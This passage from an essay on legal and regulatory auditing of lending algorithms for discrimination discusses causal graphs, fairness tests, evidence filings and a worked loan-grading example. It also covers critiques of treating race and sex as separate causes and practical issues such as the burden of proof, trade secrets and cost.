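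The regulator also has to check how the bank calculates its inputs. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that gets permission to convert salaries into its own units, then replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, so the program can discriminate by sex using an approved input.

Checking the fairness condition for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete. A single applicant whose decision changes proves that a system is unfair, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that no such applicant exists. A program with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{1000}$ possible combinations. Checking one real applicant is much easier, since with two sexes, six racial categories and two marital statuses, the regulator needs only 24 runs. If she checks 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no violation, she can be 95 percent confident that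 the program treats fewer than about one applicant in 1,000 unfairly by this definition.

The proxy test is less secure. Chockler and Halpern expect it to be manageable in practice but leave the proof to future work. They also worry that a bank might have better machine-learning tools than the regulator. The test also doesn't measure how much an input affects the decision, so a bank could fail it because of an input that has little effect.

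### Causal Cards

*Causal Humility* deals with claims that no one can check by running a program. It proposes that auditors attach a Causal Card to each claim about what causes a disparity, and gives an example for the Adult census data:

| Field | Entry on the example card |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has an identifiable causal path to high income |
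| Causal graphs considered | Graphs from three discovery algorithms, which the auditor does not assume to be equally credible |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only paths with every arrow directed count. The data don't record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. |
| Stability | The three graphs disagree about every path |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive / unresolved |
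| Response | Nobody should assert or deny a discriminatory path on the basis of one graph |

A claim is stable if it holds across the plausible alternatives, assumption-sensitive if it depends on a contestable choice, and unresolved if the evidence can't support a definite answer. Each label applies to a single claim rather than the whole graph, so one graph can support a stable claim about sex and an unresolved one about race. No numerical thresholds separate the three labels.

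The wording of a claim matters too. A compliance department summarising a report for managers could easily turn "We found no path from race under this specification" into "race does not affect income", which is a claim about the world rather than about one analysis. The card is meant to prevent this, though no one has yet tested whether it does.

*Causal Humility* gives no general rule for deciding which rival graphs are plausible enough to include. A legal body can stop a firm from listing only graphs that favour it by letting the opponent choose at least one.

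### Seven demands

An arrow is decisive if reversing or removing it would change the finding enough to affect the legal result. Most arrows in a large graph aren't decisive, so a legal body can ask for much less than a full graph:

| What each party must file | Cost | Can the opponent test it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role of each disputed variable, and whether it is allowed | Low | The role, sometimes. Whether it is allowed is a legal or moral judgement. | High, because it shows what the dispute is about |
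| Evidence for each decisive arrow | Medium to high | Yes, if it comes from records or an experiment | High |
| Known omissions | Low | Partly, by requesting the missing records | Medium, because a party may not mention the worst ones |
| Testable implications of the graph | Low once the data exist | Yes | Medium, because a test can reject a graph but not prove it |
| Results under the opponent's graph | Low | Yes | High |
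| How strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the finding | Low | The arithmetic, but not always the choice of benchmark | Medium |
| Choices fixed before anyone sees the results | Low | Yes, if a third party keeps a dated copy | High for new data, low for old data |

It makes sense to start by calculating the effect under the opponent's graph, because the result may end the argument. In the loan table, the direct effects were the same under both graphs, so the argument would end there if the law covered only direct effects.

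Evidence for an arrow is the hardest requirement to meet. Binkyte and colleagues suggest running a discovery algorithm, then asking experts to correct its graph and sort the mediators into acceptable explanations and proxies. They acknowledge that experts can disagree or start from biased assumptions. Their method is a sensible way to prepare a filing, but a judge should also see which arrows the experts changed and what evidence they had.

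A testable implication is a pattern the data should show if the graph is right. For example, if a lender's graph has no direct arrow from marital status to approval and no hidden cause linking the two, the data should show no gap in approval rates between married and unmarried applicants with the same job status. A large gap would refute the graph. Such a test won't always help, because rival graphs may predict the same patterns. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) lists the lack of methods for rejecting rival graphs as one reason people still disagree about the results of causal audits.

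A legal body cannot reasonably demand proof that a causal graph is complete and correct. Nobody can defend every arrow in a large graph or rule out every hidden common cause, so the party that had to prove the graph would always lose, whether it was an employee trying to prove discrimination or an employer trying to justify a practice.

### An example: the loan officers' grades

Suppose a regulator accuses a lender of discriminating against women. In one year, 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied. Intake officers graded each file strong or weak, and a separate team then decided whether to approve each loan.

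| | Share graded strong | Approval, strong files | Approval, weak files | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| Women | 50% | 78% | 48% | 63% |

Women's approval rate is 8 points lower than men's overall and 2 points lower at each grade. The other 6 points come from the grades, because a strong grade raises the approval rate by 30 points and men are 20 points more likely to get one. The lender argues that grades reflect the contents of the files, so at most 2 points could be discrimination, while the regulator thinks the officers mark women down.

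| | Lender files | Regulator files |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the grade | Allowed: it measures the strength of an application | Tainted: officers grade women more harshly |
| Evidence for the decisive arrow | The grading manual, and repayment rates by grade | A comparison showing that women with the same income and debts get lower grades |
| Known omissions | The approval team also sees savings, which are not in the data | It has no record of what applicants told the officers |
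| Testable implication | Hiding applicants' sex won't change the grades | Hiding it will raise women's grades |
| Result under the opponent's graph | 8 points against women | 2 points against women |
| Hidden cause | To explain the 2 points, savings could be 10 points more common among men with the same grade and raise approval by 20 points | How much an unrecorded difference would have to affect grades to explain its comparison |

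At this stage, the decision-maker may conclude that women are less likely to get a loan than men with the same grade, whichever side is right about the grades. The amount of discrimination depends on which assumptions the decision-maker accepts, and it is still unresolved whether officers mark women down because of their sex. If the lender says that savings explain the 2 points, it should produce the savings records.

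The lender and the regulator make contradictory predictions about the effect of hiding applicants' sex, so an experiment can test those predictions. The two sides agree in advance on a random sample of 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's files, which details to remove, and how to calculate the result. For each file, one new officer grades a version that shows the applicant's sex, and another grades a version with every sign of it removed. At 15 minutes per grading, this takes about 1,000 hours.

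Suppose, as before, that officers who can see applicants' sex grade 70 percent of the men's files and 50 percent of the women's as strong. With sex hidden, the figures are 70 and 60 percent. Half of the 20-point difference in grades therefore comes from knowing which applicants are women, and this lowers their approval rate by 3 percentage points ($0.10\times0.30$). With samples of this size, chance could move that estimate by about 2 points either way.

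The decision-maker may now find that the lender's officers treat applicants worse when they know the applicants are women. If the lender never produces the savings records, the decision-maker may also count the 2 points at the approval stage, for a total of 5. The remaining 3 points come from differences in the files. The experiment doesn't show whether earlier discrimination caused those differences or whether the lender may rely on them.

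If hiding applicants' sex had changed nothing, the regulator would have lost its main argument about the officers. It could still argue that the lender should not use the grade, but only under a law that covers indirect effects.

### Are race and sex separate causes?

The regrading experiment assumes that an officer's knowledge of an applicant's sex can change while the rest of the file stays the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to a similar assumption, called modularity, behind any graph that gives race or sex its own arrows. For example, an arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the two are separate, and that someone could alter the link between them without altering what sex is. They argue that modularity fails for social categories, because many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

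They compare sex with religion. It would be odd to estimate the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection, because that belief is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They argue that the association between men and mathematics is likewise part of what it means to be a man in our society.

They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination matters because of the same social patterns that a causal graph lists as separate effects of sex. They therefore doubt it helps to ask how Berkeley would have treated women in a world where equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics.

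#### The reply about perception

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying what a decision-maker perceives instead of what a person is. An experimenter can't change anyone's race but can change the name on a file. The perception also happens at a particular time, so researchers can tell which variables came before it and could not be its effects. A Harvard blog post, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, explains that this works for a specific actor, such as a jury or a firm accused of discrimination, but not for "the public" or all American employers, because they don't perceive someone's race at a single moment.

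This reply suits many legal disputes because they usually concern a specific actor. In the grading example, the arrow runs from the sex an officer sees on the file to the grade she gives. But the reply leaves out earlier events, such as an employer cutting a woman's career short. It also doesn't fit an automated lender that uses postcodes and never records race, because nobody perceives the applicant's race.

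Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also argue, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, that a prosecutor who sees that an arrested man is Black may form beliefs about where he lives and how likely the police were to have arrested him before. Suppose two files, one for a Black man and one for a white man, both record an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black man there but not the white man. Giving both files the same location would then make them differ in how unusual that location seems to the prosecutor.

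Researchers who hold the location fixed have therefore made a moral judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Suppose prosecutors charge white people more often than Black people with the same number of previous arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is discrimination against white people only if prosecutors ought to ignore that the police arrest Black people more readily.

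In *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML*, Jessica Hullman (2023) discusses an example from Hu that raises the same difficulty. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with a 3.7, one there with a 3.9 to reflect the school's racial gap in grades, or one with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer might treat Jamal the same as one of these students and worse than another.

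#### Stating what the comparison changes

Two recent papers try to keep causal models while accepting much of this criticism. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a summary of more specific attributes, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can paint an object red without choosing a shade. Similarly, race can cause a refusal even if nobody can change a person's race without changing some of the attributes that make it up. The analyst has to list those attributes, and others can then dispute the list. The summary works well only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect on the decision.

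In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) rejects the idea that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He reanalysed a randomised experiment in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. He found a preference for Hispanic candidates when candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society, but none when Hispanic and non-Hispanic candidates had the same mix of those traits. Both results are causal effects from the same experiment.

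Choosing between the direct and total effects in the loan table is a similar decision. A legal body should therefore require each party to state what its comparison changes, what it holds fixed, and why that comparison matters legally.

The regrading experiment is still useful despite the objection, because it shows that the officers gave women lower grades when they knew their sex, whatever beliefs that knowledge set off. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves say that researchers can test for discrimination if they state and defend their assumptions. But no experiment can show whether it is fair to hold a short career against an applicant. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so identifying a causal effect can't be enough to establish discrimination.

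### Deciding an unresolved case

If the lender has deleted its files, nobody can regrade them. The decision-maker could then rely on the burden of proof, take precautions or wait for better evidence.

A burden of proof always produces a decision, but not always a good one. If the regulator has to prove that the grades are tainted, the lender benefits from having deleted the files. If the lender has to prove that they aren't, it may lose even if its officers were fair. The burden should usually fall on the side that could most easily have kept or obtained the evidence, which here is the lender. The legal body should also state that its decision rests on the burden of proof because, as *Causal Humility* points out, failing to establish unfairness under one causal account doesn't prove that a system is fair.

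Precaution makes sense when mistakes are serious and the remedy is cheap and easy to reverse. If the regulator is completely right about the grades, 600 women miss out on a loan each year because of them ($10{,}000\times0.20\times0.30$). The lender could have a second officer regrade every weak file without seeing the applicant's sex. Regrading about 8,000 files a year would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. The review would cover men and women alike, so the lender wouldn't have to favour anyone because of sex. Banning the grade would be riskier, because the grade may help the lender avoid loans that people can't repay.

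Waiting for more data helps only if the new data can distinguish between the two accounts. Another year of the same records would only make the estimate of the 8-point gap more precise. Having officers grade a random half of the new files for a year without seeing applicants' sex could settle the question. The best course would be to order that experiment, require second reviews of weak files that officers graded with the sex visible, and decide the case on the burden of proof only if the results remain unclear.

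### Gaming, secrecy, private data and cost

A lender could try fifty graphs in private, choose the most favourable one and file it as if it had been chosen in advance. A filing deadline can't prevent this when the lender already has the data. A deadline works better for future applications, because the lender can't know what they will show. For old data, the best protection is to give the opponent the records and require results under the opponent's graph. Chockler and Halpern point out that a bank could also leave awkward applicants out of the data it first submits. They want the regulator to request all later applications and test samples of them regularly.

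Regulators can also choose graphs selectively, so the same rules should apply to them. *Causal Humility* warns that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to approve a system and emphasise it when they want to delay fixing one. A party that finds a real mistake in its graph after seeing the results should be able to correct it, provided it reports both sets of results.

Firms may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Binkyte and colleagues cite a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software in which experts estimated that reverse engineering could take up to eight and a half years. A regulator who can run a lender's program on altered applications doesn't need to reverse engineer it. The lender can reply that its list of inputs is valuable, and that a competitor could copy the program by studying enough of its outputs. This is a good reason to give access only to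 the regulator and to experts bound by confidentiality, but not to refuse testing.

Protected data are a harder problem because auditors need some information about race, but applicants may not trust a lender that asks for it, and some laws restrict such questions. A separate body could collect the answers and return only group totals, so that loan officers never see individual answers. But people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree, and guessing race from names and addresses would introduce other errors. An audit that relies on such guesses should list them among its known omissions and show how much they could change the finding.

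Small firms may find even a short filing expensive. Mahajan's free software can split a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts in about two seconds for 50,000 records, so the main expense is paying someone to decide which graph to use and to find evidence for it. A regulator could publish standard graphs for common products, and a company that sells the same scoring program to 200 lenders could file once for all of them.

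Demanding statistical evidence from a very small lender may also be pointless. With 100 male and 100 female applicants, an 8-point gap against women has a 95 percent interval from about 5 points in their favour to 21 points against them. The regulator would learn more by reading the lender's rules, running altered applications through its program and combining its records with those of other lenders that use the same program.
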